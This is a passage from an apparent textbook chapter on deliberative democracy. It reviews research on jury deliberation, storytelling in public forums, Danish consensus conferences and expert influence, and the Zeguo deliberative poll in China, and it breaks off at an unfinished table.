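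An evidence-driven discussion is closer to the ideal, because jurors can examine a reason before they know whose side it helps. A juror who has told the others "guilty" has a position to defend, whereas one who has only said that the witness was standing far away is still uncommitted and may find that others noticed the same thing. Devine and colleagues suggest that discussing the evidence first gives a minority more chance to form, while an early vote creates factions and increases the pressure on the smaller one.

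Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found that deadlocked juries had voted earlier than juries that reached a verdict, and had focused more on securing a verdict than on discussing the evidence. This finding is only suggestive, because these were real juries and nobody randomly assigned them a way of deliberating. A difficult case may explain both the early vote and the deadlock.

Procedure can change a verdict even if it changes nobody's mind. Suppose a railway company is liable only if it was careless and its carelessness caused the accident, and three jurors have these opinions:

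| | Careless? | Caused the accident? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |

If the jurors vote on the verdict, the company wins by two to one. If they vote on each condition in turn, it loses, because two jurors think it was careless and two think the carelessness caused the accident. Where either condition is enough for liability, voting on each in turn can instead favour the company. Kameda (1991) assigned mock juries different procedures for working through a civil case with two conditions. The procedure affected how often they found the defendant liable, and the direction of the effect depended on whether the law required both conditions or only one. So "start from the evidence" is good advice for discussing a question, but it doesn't settle what the group should vote on, and people who agree about every argument may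 still disagree about that.

Whichever style they adopt, juries do some parts of the job better than others. Devine and colleagues conclude that they are fairly good at recalling the facts of a case and correcting each other's factual errors. They understand the judge's legal instructions poorly, and discussion does not fix this. This makes sense if discussion works by pooling what people know, because jurors who have all misunderstood an instruction have no correct understanding of it to share.

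### Putting a price on wrongdoing

In civil trials, juries sometimes award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, on top of compensation for the victim. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, studied how discussion affects these awards. They formed about 500 six-person mock juries from more than 3,000 jury-eligible people in the Phoenix area. Each jury considered one of fifteen injury cases. In one case, a train hit a driver who had gone around a crossing gate that the railway had left closed for over an hour. The jurors first gave private judgments and then had to agree on a punishment, both as a rating from 0 to 8 and as a sum of money.

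On the rating scale, discussion made high ratings higher and low ratings lower, much as the theory of group polarization predicts. A jury's monetary award was typically higher than the amount its median member had favoured beforehand, and in 27% of juries it was at least as high as the amount the harshest member had favoured. Discussion also made awards less predictable instead of cancelling out the six members' eccentricities, so similar cases could lead to wildly different sums.

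Schkade and colleagues attribute the increase to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for punishing a company more are easier to make than arguments for punishing it less. Averaging could also explain part of the increase. Suppose six members of the nuclear waste forum are setting compensation for the valley, and privately favour $100,000, $200,000, $200,000, $300,000, $400,000 and $5 million. The median is $250,000, but the average is over $1 million, so a group that simply averaged its members' figures would award about four times the median without any discussion. But averaging cannot explain why 27% of juries awarded at least as much as their harshest member had favoured, so discussion must also have raised some awards.

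Jurors judged the same cases whether they gave ratings or dollar amounts, so the kind of answer a forum must give can affect how discussion changes that answer. Jurors have some shared idea of what an 8 means on a scale from 0 to 8, but dollar amounts have no upper limit, and few people know what sum would hurt a railway company. A forum that must choose a number with no upper limit would do well to ask for comparisons with other cases first.

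### Racially mixed juries

Supporters of diverse juries usually argue that people with different experiences bring different information. Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, tested this with 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan. Most of the participants were on jury duty at the time. Some juries were all white, and others had four white and two Black members. All the juries watched a video summary of the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault.

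The racially mixed juries deliberated for longer than the all-white ones, discussed more of the facts and made fewer factual errors. Much of the improvement came from the white jurors, who cited more facts and made fewer mistakes when Black jurors were present. In a private vote before deliberation, 50.5% of white jurors in all-white groups favoured conviction, compared with 33.8% of white jurors in mixed groups and 23.3% of Black jurors. At that point, the white jurors could see who was in their group but could not yet have learned anything from the Black jurors.

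Sommers suggests that this reminded white jurors to guard against prejudice, which made them consider the evidence more carefully. The lower number of errors supports that explanation, though some jurors may also have leaned towards acquittal to avoid seeming prejudiced. Only one jury convicted, so the experiment could not show whether mixed juries reached different decisions, and nobody can tell which verdict was right. A later test varied the strength of the evidence. Writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Bergold reports that more diverse juries were no better than others at telling a strong case from a weak one. A more thorough discussion improves the process but may not improve the verdict.

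*The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues, 2023) used the punitive-damages experiment to examine whether jurors of colour change outcomes. On average, these jurors favoured harsher punishment for companies. Their JOP Blog summary, *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, reports that after the first round of discussion, both white jurors and jurors of colour privately favoured harsher punishment if their group had more members of colour. But groups with more members of colour did not reach harsher unanimous verdicts. Jurors whose views differed from their group's were also at a disadvantage in pulling the verdict towards their own position, and this disadvantage was about 50% larger for jurors of colour than for white jurors.

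In real trials, too, a difference between jurors can disappear before the verdict. According to *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials*, in Washington, D.C., drug cases with minority defendants, Black jurors were less likely than white jurors to vote for conviction on the first ballot but not on the final one. They may have been persuaded or may have given in.

*Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* (2025) uses transcripts from 407 of the punitive-damages groups to look for an explanation. Members of colour spoke less than white members and stated their preferred punishment less often, even after the analysis controlled for education, income and preferences. Groups took up a dissenting member's preference more often when that member was white. All these groups had to reach unanimous decisions, a rule that had brought outnumbered women closer to an equal share of the talk in the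 experiment on gender. The gap between white members and members of colour persisted under this rule, even in groups with two members of colour instead of one.

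## Do stories and emotion help or harm deliberation?

Much of what jurors hear in court is a story. A witness describes what happened to her, the judge decides which parts the jury may consider, and the other side's lawyer challenges her account. A member of a citizens' assembly can also describe what happened to her, usually without these checks. Her story may affect people more than an hour of statistics. Theorists of deliberation disagree about whether such stories bring a discussion closer to the ideal or further from it.

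### Does a reason need a particular style?

On the stricter view, a claim deserves weight only if the speaker supports it with reasons that others can assess. An old version of this view treats any appeal to feeling as a trick. *Public Reason that Speaks to People* (Chambers, 2007) quotes Kant's definition of rhetoric as the art "of deceiving by means of beautiful illusion". The best argument for strictness is that a norm binds people who have never had the speaker's experiences, so they need grounds they can examine for themselves. They can check a statistic or show that a conclusion doesn't follow, but they can hardly question someone's account of her own suffering without seeming to call her a liar. This shields her claim from criticism, whereas in ideal discourse every claim is open to it. Admitting stories may also only replace one inequality of skill with another, since some people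 tell them much better than others.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the best-known reply. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she distinguished external exclusion, which keeps people out of the discussion, from internal exclusion, in which people take part but others discount what they say because of how they say it. According to Chambers, Young thought the supposedly neutral, dispassionate style was often rhetoric itself, since it can make a self-interested claim look impartial. People accused of lacking neutrality also tend to have less power. Young's most influential point was that rhetoric can improve understanding, because a speaker who wants to reach a particular audience has to consider what that audience needs and cares about.

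Young wanted to add greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to argument. Greeting means openly acknowledging the people one hopes to persuade. At the nuclear waste forum, an engineer might begin her answer to the lorry driver by saying that he drives the valley road every day and she doesn't. Storytelling conveys experience to people who don't share it. *Elements of communicative democracy*, from Internet: Knowledge and Community, quotes Young as saying that these forms "supplement argument" where people start with little shared understanding.

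So Young did not propose to replace reasons with feelings, and a strict theorist can accept a story as evidence for a premise. The remaining dispute is whether restating the story as a plain claim loses anything important. Engelken-Jorge distinguishes a weak conception of narrative from a strong one. In the weak conception, narrative is one rhetorical device among others. In the strong conception, people need narrative to communicate or argue about some subjects, including collective identities and the validity of values. If the strong conception is right, an ideal of deliberation without stories would be incomplete, however much time and information its participants had.

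### A refused benefit

Suppose a forum is discussing disability benefits, and one member says:

> I've got arthritis. Some mornings I can walk to the shop and some mornings I can't get down the stairs. The form asked if I could walk fifty metres, yes or no, and I put yes, because that day I could. They turned me down. The appeal took seven months. By then I'd sold the car and I'd more or less stopped seeing people.

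If she is telling the truth, the harm has occurred at least once. Her account also suggests that it occurs because the form has no place for an illness that varies from day to day. The agency's statistics might never show this, because its records don't distinguish mistaken refusals from correct ones. The other members also learn something about what the refusal was like. She lost seven months of company, and they might not have realized that back pay after a successful appeal doesn't make up for that.

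She cannot tell them how common such refusals are, whether a looser form would admit many people who don't qualify, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. A restatement such as "the form misclassifies people with variable conditions" keeps the part of her account that the agency could act on but omits most of what would help members judge how bad the mistake is.

What the forum can infer about frequency depends on how she came to speak. Suppose 5 of 100 randomly chosen members have applied for the benefit, and a member tells such a story only if the agency wrongly refused her, and always in that case. If the agency wrongly refuses a share r of applicants, then

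chance of hearing at least one story = 1 − (1 − r)⁵

This is about 10% if r is 2%, and 67% if r is 20%. Hearing a story therefore multiplies the odds of the higher rate over the lower one by seven. The story would be just as moving if the organizers had gone looking for a wrongly refused applicant to give evidence, but they would have found one at either rate, so the members would learn nothing about which rate is right.

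### What participants use stories for

People in actual forums tell stories for several purposes, only some of which resemble giving evidence. Black and Lubensky (2013), in *Deliberative Design and Storytelling in the Australian Citizens' Parliament*, studied a four-day event whose members talked in groups of six or seven. The organizers set complex analytic tasks each day, but members still told stories. Black and Lubensky point out that even the modest stories people tell to introduce themselves can build relationships and reveal what they value. Stories used as arguments can sharpen a disagreement or connect different people's experiences.

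Black (2008), in *Listening to the City*, found a similar range in online discussions that AmericaSpeaks hosted about rebuilding the World Trade Center site in Lower Manhattan. Besides introductions and the two kinds of argument, the range included stories of transformation. Polletta and Lee (2006), who studied the same forum, concluded that stories helped participants put forward unfamiliar views and find unexpected agreement. A story leaves its point partly open, so listeners can take it up without conceding anything. But participants were reluctant to tell stories in discussions they regarded as technical. The wording of a benefits form would probably seem technical to most people, so the woman with arthritis might keep quiet when her experience was most useful.

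Even legislators tell stories. Jaramillo and Steiner, in *Deliberative Transformative Moments*, mention a Swiss parliamentary committee that discussed a language bill over eight sessions. Many members told personal stories at first, but fewer did so later. This was probably the same committee whose best sessions researchers later used as a standard for good deliberation. Members may have needed to learn how the others saw the language problem before they could argue about clauses, though they may also have had no more stories to tell.

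### Discussions between former enemies

The most detailed evidence on whether stories raise or lower the quality of discussion comes from three countries with recent or continuing violence. Jaramillo, Maia and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberation Across Deep Divisions*, brought together former guerrillas and paramilitaries in Colombia, Serbs and Bosniaks in Srebrenica, and police officers and residents of poor neighbourhoods in Brazil. The 458 participants met in 40 groups. Moderators asked one question about how to achieve peace or a better future, then did not intervene. Most participants were not selected by lot. The Colombians, for instance, could attend in place of compulsory tutorials and keep their full stipend.

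The researchers judged whether each speech kept the discussion at a high or low level or moved it from one to the other. At a high level, people listen to each other with respect and stay on a common topic. In one Colombian group, two of the researchers agreed on 98 of 107 speeches.

| Place | What the speaker did | Change in level |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Described police sending him away from a rich part of Bogotá, and called this discrimination | Raised |
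| Colombia | Mentioned going to jail but not why, then answered a question about it confusedly | Lowered |
| Srebrenica | Told a woman who had given up on voting that abstaining helps those in power | Raised |
| Srebrenica | Said that as a single mother she had no law to protect her | Lowered |
| Brazil | Aged 14, recognized the sacrifices of the police and suggested talking to them during their breaks | Raised |
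| Brazil | After describing an officer who had not helped her, said sarcastically that he must have been out for a walk | Lowered |

Arguments and stories raised the level of deliberation about equally often, but stories lowered it far more often. *Personal Stories and Deliberative Transformative Moments* (Steiner, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2017) reports that stories harmed deliberation as often as they helped it. The helpful ones gave useful detail and connected it to the issue, while the harmful ones were superficial and unconnected. *Rationality and Deliberative Transformative Moments* (Steiner, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2017) reports only one argument that lowered the level. A senior police officer in Brazil spoke for nine minutes, so arrogantly that the discussion stopped. His rank and manner probably did more damage than his reasoning.

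These results favour argument less than they seem to. The coders recorded a fall in level when a speech was off the topic or made no sense, so unconnected stories lowered it partly by definition. The comparison also counts only changes of level, so if people told twenty times as many stories as they made arguments, a single story could be no riskier than a single argument. The arguments weren't especially formal either, and the reply about abstaining from elections was one sentence long. Vamvakas (2017), in *Review of Deliberation across Deeply Divided Societies*, notes that the researchers adopted a less demanding test of rationality because many participants had little schooling. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that only graduates can argue, but it doesn't show that the formal style Young objected to helps deliberation.

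The coding also reflects a position on what Young and her critics dispute. The single mother in Srebrenica made a claim about how the law treats people like her, which the others would want to hear in ideal discourse. But she didn't explain what had gone wrong, so they had little to answer. In the Brazilian case, Jaramillo and colleagues blame the young woman's sarcasm. But the two officers had responded to her story by suggesting that their colleague might have been off duty and that she should have called out to him. On Young's account, the trouble may have started with that response, because the officers defended the police before acknowledging that somebody had nearly robbed her.

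Jaramillo and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation, which would take an experiment in which moderators encouraged stories in some groups and forbade them in others. Their practical conclusion is that an argument backed by a relevant story helps most. *Which types of reason-giving and storytelling are good for deliberation?* (2020) looked at legislative hearings and face-to-face groups in Brazil discussing whether to lower the age of criminal responsibility. It warns against generalizing about either reason-giving or storytelling, since both varied in structure and purpose between good and bad stretches of discussion.

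Better discussion also did not always reach the hardest questions. Vamvakas reports that some groups in all three countries reached agreements after long stretches of high-quality discussion. The Brazilian groups dealt directly with why so many residents and police officers die, but people in Colombia and Srebrenica agreed on everyday matters such as better education and what to do about stray dogs.

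### Respect and persuasion

Stories may improve opponents' regard for each other more than their knowledge. The Living Library's *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* found that people gain an opponent's respect by sharing personal experiences, especially of harm, because the opponent comes to see them as more rational. Most people expect facts to have this effect. Mutual respect is part of the ideal, so this finding supports Young's view. But the paper also found that in moral disagreements people treat personal experience as truer than objective facts. Somebody who regards the woman's account of her seven months as truer than the agency's error rate will respect her but may still get the policy wrong.

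In "deep canvassing", trained campaigners ask residents open questions, listen at length to their stories and then share their own. Beyond Intractability's *Rosa Zubizarreta-Ada* reports that repeated studies have found lasting changes of view. In the Dallas deliberative poll, by contrast, most of the shift in policy views had disappeared within ten months. But a canvasser is not taking part in ideal discourse, because she arrives knowing which view she wants the resident to hold and does not expect to change her own.

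Reasons also affect opinions. At Europolis, Gerber and colleagues found that participants changed their views more often when the discussion contained rational justification. This does not show that stories had no effect there. Groups may also have argued most carefully about questions their members were still undecided on.

### What can go wrong

A mother at the nuclear waste forum might say that her son developed leukaemia after the family moved near a storage site. Even if she is sincere, her account cannot establish that the site caused his illness, and few people would want to tell her so. Her story is vivid, and nobody at the forum speaks about the children needed for comparison, who include thousands of healthy children living near storage sites and ill children living far from them.

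A campaign group with a hundred true stories can manipulate participants without lying by sending only the most upsetting one, and fact-checkers will find nothing wrong with it. Organizers could prevent this by drawing, say, ten witnesses at random from everyone who applied for the benefit, including people who received it without trouble. Ten are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but nobody would have chosen them for their emotional impact.

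Storytelling can also burden the people it is supposed to help. If a forum has two disabled members, the others may look to them whenever disability comes up. The two must either relive a painful experience in front of strangers or let the discussion go ahead without it. Others may also ask them about their disability and never about the budget. Young argued that people should listen to every way of speaking, which does not mean expecting particular people to tell stories. Organizers can accept written or anonymous accounts, and can collect them from outside the forum so that no member has to provide one.

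Listeners may also judge the person telling a story instead of the story itself. Myers and Mendelberg describe testing for equality by checking whether a piece of information has the same influence no matter who introduces it. This test would show whether the account of the benefits form persuades people less when it comes from a man with a strong accent than from a retired teacher.

### Change the forum or change the ideal?

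Habermas's rules already allow participants to express attitudes, desires and needs, so the ideal never had to exclude the woman with arthritis. Steiner and colleagues say that Habermas initially dismissed personal stories as a contribution to good deliberation. This was a mistake by the ideal's own standards, which require that everyone be able to accept the consequences of a norm. People who have no idea what a consequence is like for those who bear it have not fully understood what they are accepting. The description of the ideal should therefore make clear that "full information" includes this knowledge, and that a reason can come in any style as long as others may question it. The strong conception implies that people can convey such knowledge only through narrative. Whether they can is a philosophical question that counting rises and falls in real discussions cannot settle.

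Most of the dangers, by contrast, arise in real forums. In ideal discourse nobody selects witnesses for effect, and there is time to hear every applicant for disability benefits, including those whose stories are dull. A forum with one afternoon for the subject cannot hear them all. Its members would probably learn more from ten applicants drawn at random, followed by the agency's figures on successful appeals, than from the figures alone or a single memorable witness.

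## Can lay people deliberate well on technical questions?

Anyone can understand a claimant's account of a refused benefit. But if an engineer tells the nuclear waste forum that a steel container will last 300 years in wet clay, few of the other members can check her calculation, so the rest have to decide whether to believe her. In ideal discourse they could study corrosion for as long as they liked, but a real forum has only a few days and the engineers its organizers could find.

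Denmark developed the consensus conference to have lay people deliberate on technical questions. It is a form of technology assessment, the official study of a technology's likely effects before anyone decides what to do about it. Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, traces the format to the US National Institutes of Health, which began holding conferences of medical experts in 1977 to settle a controversy over breast cancer screening. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which advised the Danish parliament, adapted the format by replacing the experts with lay people. Researchers call this participatory technology assessment. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, but it consulted specialists and interest groups and did not regularly involve ordinary citizens.

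### The Danish method

*The Danish Board of Technology* (Heierbacher) describes how the Board chose its topics, and *Experts on public trial* (Blok 2007) explains how a conference then worked.

1. Members of parliament, organizations and citizens suggested well over 100 topics a year. The Board's governors chose six or seven projects, and one or two of these usually became consensus conferences.
2. Organizers recruited 14 to 16 citizens, normally through advertisements, and tried to include people of different ages and backgrounds. They also appointed a planning committee of six to eight specialists to keep the project balanced.
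3. The panel met for two preparatory weekends and read introductory material, which the planning committee had approved.
4. During this preparation, the panel wrote its own questions and chose experts from a list that the planning committee had drawn up.
5. At the four-day conference, the experts answered the questions in public and the panel cross-examined them.
6. The panel withdrew to write a report that all its members could accept, then presented it to politicians and the press.

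Writing the questions let members pursue what puzzled them, even if whoever wrote the briefing had thought it unimportant. They had less freedom in choosing experts, because they could hardly ask for someone they had never heard of.

### What panels learned and what came of it

Britain held its first consensus conference in 1994, on plant biotechnology. More than 400 people answered newspaper advertisements, and a steering committee chose 16 of them. According to The Open University's *Consensus conferences*, the panel included a road sweeper, an airline pilot and a school student. Times Higher Education reported at the time that the panel took two weekends to settle on seven questions. The panel then spent three days discussing them with experts, including one from a seed company and one from Greenpeace, and wrote an eight-page report without outside help.

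The Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology* describes the panel's report as informative but rather bland, and attributes this to the need for everyone to agree on the text. The report had negligible influence on policy. The organizers had chosen the date because they wanted to try the method, and the government had no pressing decision to make about plant biotechnology at the time. A second British conference in 1999, on radioactive waste, was part of a wider public consultation and had much more influence. Lay people had not become more competent in the five years between the two conferences, so a panel's influence is a poor measure of how well it deliberated.

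The first American conference took place near Boston in April 1997. Its 15 panelists discussed telecommunications policy, and six had never used the internet. Seven to nine months later, Guston and a class of graduate students interviewed 14 of the panelists and most of the experts and organizers. Nine panelists said they had learned "a lot" or "some" about telecommunications, and twelve said they better understood the technological issues facing the country. All of them had followed the subject in the news since. Researchers tested participants' knowledge at the Manchester deliberative poll, but nobody tested these panelists, so their answers show only that most of them felt they had learned something.

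Eleven of the 20 experts and organizers said they had learned something about public participation, for example that ordinary citizens "can make reasoned judgments". Most of them had already favoured participation, and sceptics might have been harder to convince. Nobody Guston interviewed could name a public decision that the panel had affected. Congress had passed a major telecommunications law the year before, and the panelists chose to avoid the questions still on the official agenda.

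The Danish Board later tried involving far more people for much less time. World Wide Views brought together about 4,000 citizens in 38 countries on one day in 2009, before the Copenhagen climate summit. Its 2015 event on climate and energy drew 10,000 citizens to 97 debates in 76 countries, by its own count. Participants everywhere received the same information and voted on the same prepared questions, so countries could be compared. But participants could not write their own questions or choose whom to hear.

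Evaluators of the 2015 event found that participants had come mainly to learn and to influence policy, and that they were broadly satisfied, though satisfaction is weak evidence that they understood the science.

### Who chooses the experts?

The Boston organizers contacted about 100 experts to find 16 speakers. Seven of the speakers came from companies, and six of the 16 sat on the 12-member steering committee that oversaw the project. The organizers could not afford to pay the experts to stay, so the panel never questioned them all together, which would have been its best opportunity to hear one expert answer another.

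The panel heard three enthusiasts for computers in schools and no critic. One member of the steering committee came away believing there was no evidence that computers improved learning, and complained that the panel had "joined the rush to hardwire every school". Guston suggests that the panelists may have used a different standard of evidence, or valued something other than test results. But three speakers who agree can easily give the impression that most experts agree, even if the organizers just failed to find a critic.

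The same panel was more independent about money. Companies had supplied more of its speakers than any other sector, yet it recommended that high-tech firms give part of their earnings to communities and non-profit organizations. Its members could decide for themselves what companies owed the public, but they needed someone to tell them what research had found about whether computers help children learn. One panel cannot establish a general pattern, but this is what we would expect if experts influence a panel's factual beliefs more than its values.

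Organizers also influence a panel through the question they ask. In May 2003 a Danish panel considered whether the government should use environmental economics, which puts a price on pollution and natural benefits, to make policy. The government had already embraced the approach. The Board wanted to avoid a polarized debate, so it asked about the approach's strengths and weaknesses. Its briefing opened with the assumption that environmental economics would become more influential. The panel concluded that the method could be useful if the government met certain conditions. Blok thinks the framing was an important reason for this conditional approval, although the panel was free to say no.

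*The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares two 1998 conferences, one on electricity and one on genetically modified food, and concludes that how democratic such a conference is depends heavily on how the issue is initially framed.

### Do panels challenge the experts?

The 2003 panel did challenge the economists in its report. It pointed out that they disagreed with each other, asked them to state their uncertainties openly, and objected that they treated people as consumers rather than citizens. Nine of the 19 experts were economists, but the most effective criticism came from a natural scientist and an environmental sociologist who both understood the technical details.

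Parts of the sociologist's talk reappeared almost word for word in the panel's report, so the panel had challenged one group of experts by relying on another. That may be the best a lay panel can do, since its members could hardly have worked out a technical objection in a few days. They may have recognized that her argument was better, or deferred to the speaker who made the best use of the occasion. Blok could not tell which, because the panel wrote its report in private.

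The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 provides a larger test of experts' influence. Researchers used automatic captions to transcribe more than 380,000 spoken words from 64 expert presentations, 24 question sessions and 19 other items such as opening speeches. A statistical program then grouped words that tended to occur together into topics, such as pensions or housing, and estimated how much of each session was about each topic.

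The more an expert talked about a topic, the more of the next question session that topic took up. A topic that an expert spoke about almost exclusively was likely to fill about half of that session. Opening speeches and other items had no such effect. The researchers concluded that experts structured the discussion without dominating it.

This shows that the experts influenced what members discussed, but not whether they influenced members' opinions. A session in which members attacked an economist's pension forecast would score the same as one in which they accepted it. The members' table discussions were private, so the researchers had to use the question sessions instead. Much of the talk in these sessions came from the experts, and people naturally ask a pensions expert about pensions. The finding therefore rules out that members ignored the experts, but it doesn't show whether members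 trusted them too much.

Members also responded less to female experts. The researchers compared the share of the question session spent on an expert's main topic with the share of the expert's talk spent on it. The difference was about 22 percentage points less favourable for women than for men. The researchers could not explain this gap, and women gave only 23 of the 64 presentations. If members paid less attention to evidence because a woman presented it, this is the kind of discounting Lynn Sanders warned about. One analysis also found that academics had less influence than other speakers, but a second analysis did not confirm this.

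### Facts, values and the numbers that contain both

Members of a lay panel have to rely on others for facts such as how fast steel corrodes, but they can ask the engineer how she knows, whether other engineers disagree and what would change her mind. Her training gives her no special authority on whether a small risk to the valley is worth taking for the benefit of the whole country. Members still need to hear from people in the valley, but they don't need an expert to tell them what fairness requires.

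Lars Klüver of the Danish Board believed that consensus conferences work by combining the two. The Open University's *The consensus conference concept* explains his view that panelists gain knowledge and may change their opinions but keep their basic values. If so, they would be moving towards their full-consideration attitudes, which by definition fit their values. But this is hard to test because researchers cannot always tell a value from an opinion. Someone who becomes more willing to accept the waste site may have learned that it is safer than she thought, or may have come to care less about the valley.

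Many technical figures also contain value judgments. To compare future damage with present costs, economists use a discount rate r:

value today = damage / (1 + r)ᵗ

where t is the number of years until the damage occurs. Suppose a leak in 200 years would cause $1 billion of damage. At a rate of 3%, that counts as $2.7 million today. At 1% it counts as $137 million, and at 0% as the full $1 billion. A $50 million barrier that would certainly prevent the leak is therefore a waste of money at 3% and a bargain at 1%.

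The choice of discount rate depends partly on facts, such as how fast investments grow. It also depends on how much the welfare of people in 200 years should count, which an economist is no better placed to judge than a lorry driver. If a panel accepts a 3% rate as a technical detail, it leaves one of its most important moral decisions to the economist.

The Danish panel nearly had this problem in 2003. It had grouped its questions so that economists mostly answered the technical ones and other experts the ethical ones, which made it easy to miss the value judgments in the economists' methods. When the sociologist proposed a discount rate of zero, the economists had to defend their own rates, and the panel saw that they disagreed. Organizers could rely less on luck for such discoveries by asking every expert which of their figures would change if they held different values.

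### Why parliaments made little use of the reports

Danish panels sometimes influenced the law. After the 1987 conference on gene technology, parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a research programme. A later panel's opposition to blood tests for job applicants contributed to a ban in 1992. But these successes were unusual. Heierbacher reports a survey in which 75% of Danish members of parliament knew about consensus conferences, but only 13% of those members thought the conferences sometimes led to parliamentary debates or initiatives.

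One reason was that some reports arrived years before parliament took up the issue, and others a few months after it had decided. Parliament seldom asked for the projects, so its members had no particular reason to wait for the results. Many members also doubted that public participation could produce good decisions. In 2003 the parliamentary group on environmental policy did not discuss the panel's report, and Blok suggests this was partly because the government was already committed to environmental economics.

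Members of parliament could also reasonably object to being bound by 15 volunteers. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed and interviewed members and concluded that participation should help representative institutions assess technology, without replacing those institutions. Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States, and found that what the conferences could achieve differed greatly between political systems. The Danish method worked through the Danish Board's links to parliament, so it could not be expected to have the same effect when private organizations ran it in Boston.

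Even those links did not last. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and one of the Boston organizers suggested that the office might have had more defenders if it had involved the public. The Danish Board had involved the public for more than twenty years, but this evidently did not give it enough political protection to keep its state grant after 2011. It continued as an independent foundation.

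The method has survived, though it no longer holds the special position it once did in Denmark. Governments also send technical questions to larger citizens' assemblies, such as the 2026 assembly on artificial intelligence in North Rhine-Westphalia. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026) still describes a panel of 12 to 16 people who prepare over two weekends and then question witnesses in public. Its criteria for assessing the method include timing and institutional commitment. A sponsor can improve both before recruiting anyone, by choosing a decision the government has not yet made and getting the responsible minister to promise a written reply.

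## What can deliberation achieve when an authoritarian government controls it?

In 2005 the Communist Party officials who ran Zeguo, a township in eastern China, promised to build the public works that a random sample of residents rated highest after a day of discussion, and they kept the promise. Few elected governments have given a mini-public so much influence. But the residents could not add projects to the list they rated, vote the officials out or found a party that proposed different projects.

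### Influence without power

*Authoritarian Deliberation*, by the political scientists Baogang He and Mark Warren (2011), separates deliberation from democracy, though the two usually go together. Deliberation influences people by giving them reasons, whereas democracy gives the people affected by a decision powers of their own, such as votes and rights. Suppose a minister moves a nuclear waste site because villagers point out that the access road floods. The villagers have changed the decision by argument, but if they cannot remove the minister, or ask whether the country should produce the waste at all, their deliberation is authoritarian.

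*Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren 2017) suggests several reasons why authoritarian rulers would want deliberation. It can tell them what is going wrong, which people who only take orders have little reason to report. It can also help secure compliance. The party can buy its members' loyalty and let prominent dissidents emigrate, but it can't do either for hundreds of millions of citizens, and repression is costly. Forums give citizens' complaints an outlet that officials control. Consultation can also make decisions seem legitimate when the party's ideology no longer does so and economic development leaves some people worse off. Local officials benefit too, because an open process protects them from suspicion of bribery and spreads the blame for unpopular decisions.

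These motives require different amounts of real discussion. An official who wants to share the blame needs only a well-attended meeting, but one who wants information has a reason to let people speak freely, at least about matters such as sewers, because he learns nothing if they tell him what he hopes to hear.

### The Zeguo poll

*Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (Fishkin, He and colleagues, 2010) describes a deliberative poll that chose among 30 projects drawn up by officials in Zeguo, including roads, parks and sewage works. The projects would have cost 137 million yuan in total, but the officials expected to raise about 40 million, enough for ten to twelve of them. Fishkin, He and their colleagues had helped to prepare the poll's questionnaire and briefing, so they were assessing their own work.

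The organizers drew 275 people at random from the household register and paid them 50 yuan each, then about $6. On 9 April, 257 of them (93%) attended, and 235 completed both questionnaires. Participants followed the usual procedure of a deliberative poll, in 16 groups moderated by local schoolteachers. They rated every project from 0 (extremely unimportant) to 10 (extremely important) before and after the discussion.

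| Project | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Early sewage work for the whole town | 8.92 | 9.71 |
| Danyan sewage treatment | 7.53 | 9.14 |
| Wenchang Main Avenue, a road through many villages | 8.25 | 9.24 |
| Citizen Park, for recreation | 6.96 | 7.44 |
| Donghe Road reconstruction | 7.14 | 5.83 |
| Wenchang Park, second stage | 5.18 | 3.50 |

Ratings changed significantly for 12 of the 30 projects, but not for Citizen Park. Projects that would benefit the whole town tended to gain support, while those for particular villages tended to lose it (the correlation between breadth of benefit and change in rating was 0.66). Fishkin and colleagues interpret this as a growth in public spirit. Self-interest could also explain it, because a resident who learns that a road will not come near her village has a selfish reason to prefer sewage works that will serve her. The comparison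 of average ratings for each project also covers only 81 to 167 of the 235 participants.

The average share of correct answers to four factual questions rose from 31% to 42%, compared with about 24% expected from guessing. The questions covered topics such as the number of parks in the town, and none tested whether participants understood the sewage plans. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that learning drove much of the change in priorities. They found a clear link between the two for three of the six groups of projects they tested, but not for sewage treatment. Nearly everyone rated sewage treatment highly by the end, so there was little variation in ratings for knowledge to explain.

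Opinion in the poll did not generally drift towards the views of the advantaged. Average opinion moved away from the initial view of entrepreneurs and merchants on eight of the ten groups of projects, and away from men's initial view on six. Discussion groups polarized in 47.5% of cases. Their members' views converged in 70.6% of cases, a larger share than in the 21 deliberative polls discussed earlier, and converged most on projects that would benefit everyone.

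The results surprised Jiang Zhaohua, the township's party secretary, who had expected less support for sewage works and more for roads and for projects to improve the town's image. The local People's Congress, the township's legislature, approved the results, and the town built all twelve of the top-rated projects and none of the others. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that the party's authority made the promise easier to keep. Jiang said, "Although I gave up some final decision-making power, we gain more power back."

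A second poll in March 2006 helped choose that year's projects. Jiang afterwards appointed an official for the environment and found about a million yuan more for environmental work. In 2008 residents discussed the entire town budget. *The Enhancement of Deliberative Democracy in Local China* (He and Lang) quotes participants who disagreed over whether to spend 2 million yuan on a historic pavilion or put subsistence allowances first. Seventy-five of the local congress's 97 deputies watched the 2008 poll, and the deputies adjusted the budget when they met a week later.

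### How close was Zeguo to the ideal?

Emilie Frenkiel, a political scientist, studied Zeguo and other Chinese forums between 2013 and 2020. *Participatory budgeting and political representation in China* (Frenkiel 2020) adds details that the organizers' article omits, including that officials watched the 2005 discussions but could not join in. The table combines both accounts with He and Warren's description of Chinese politics.

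| Condition | Inside the meeting | Around the meeting |
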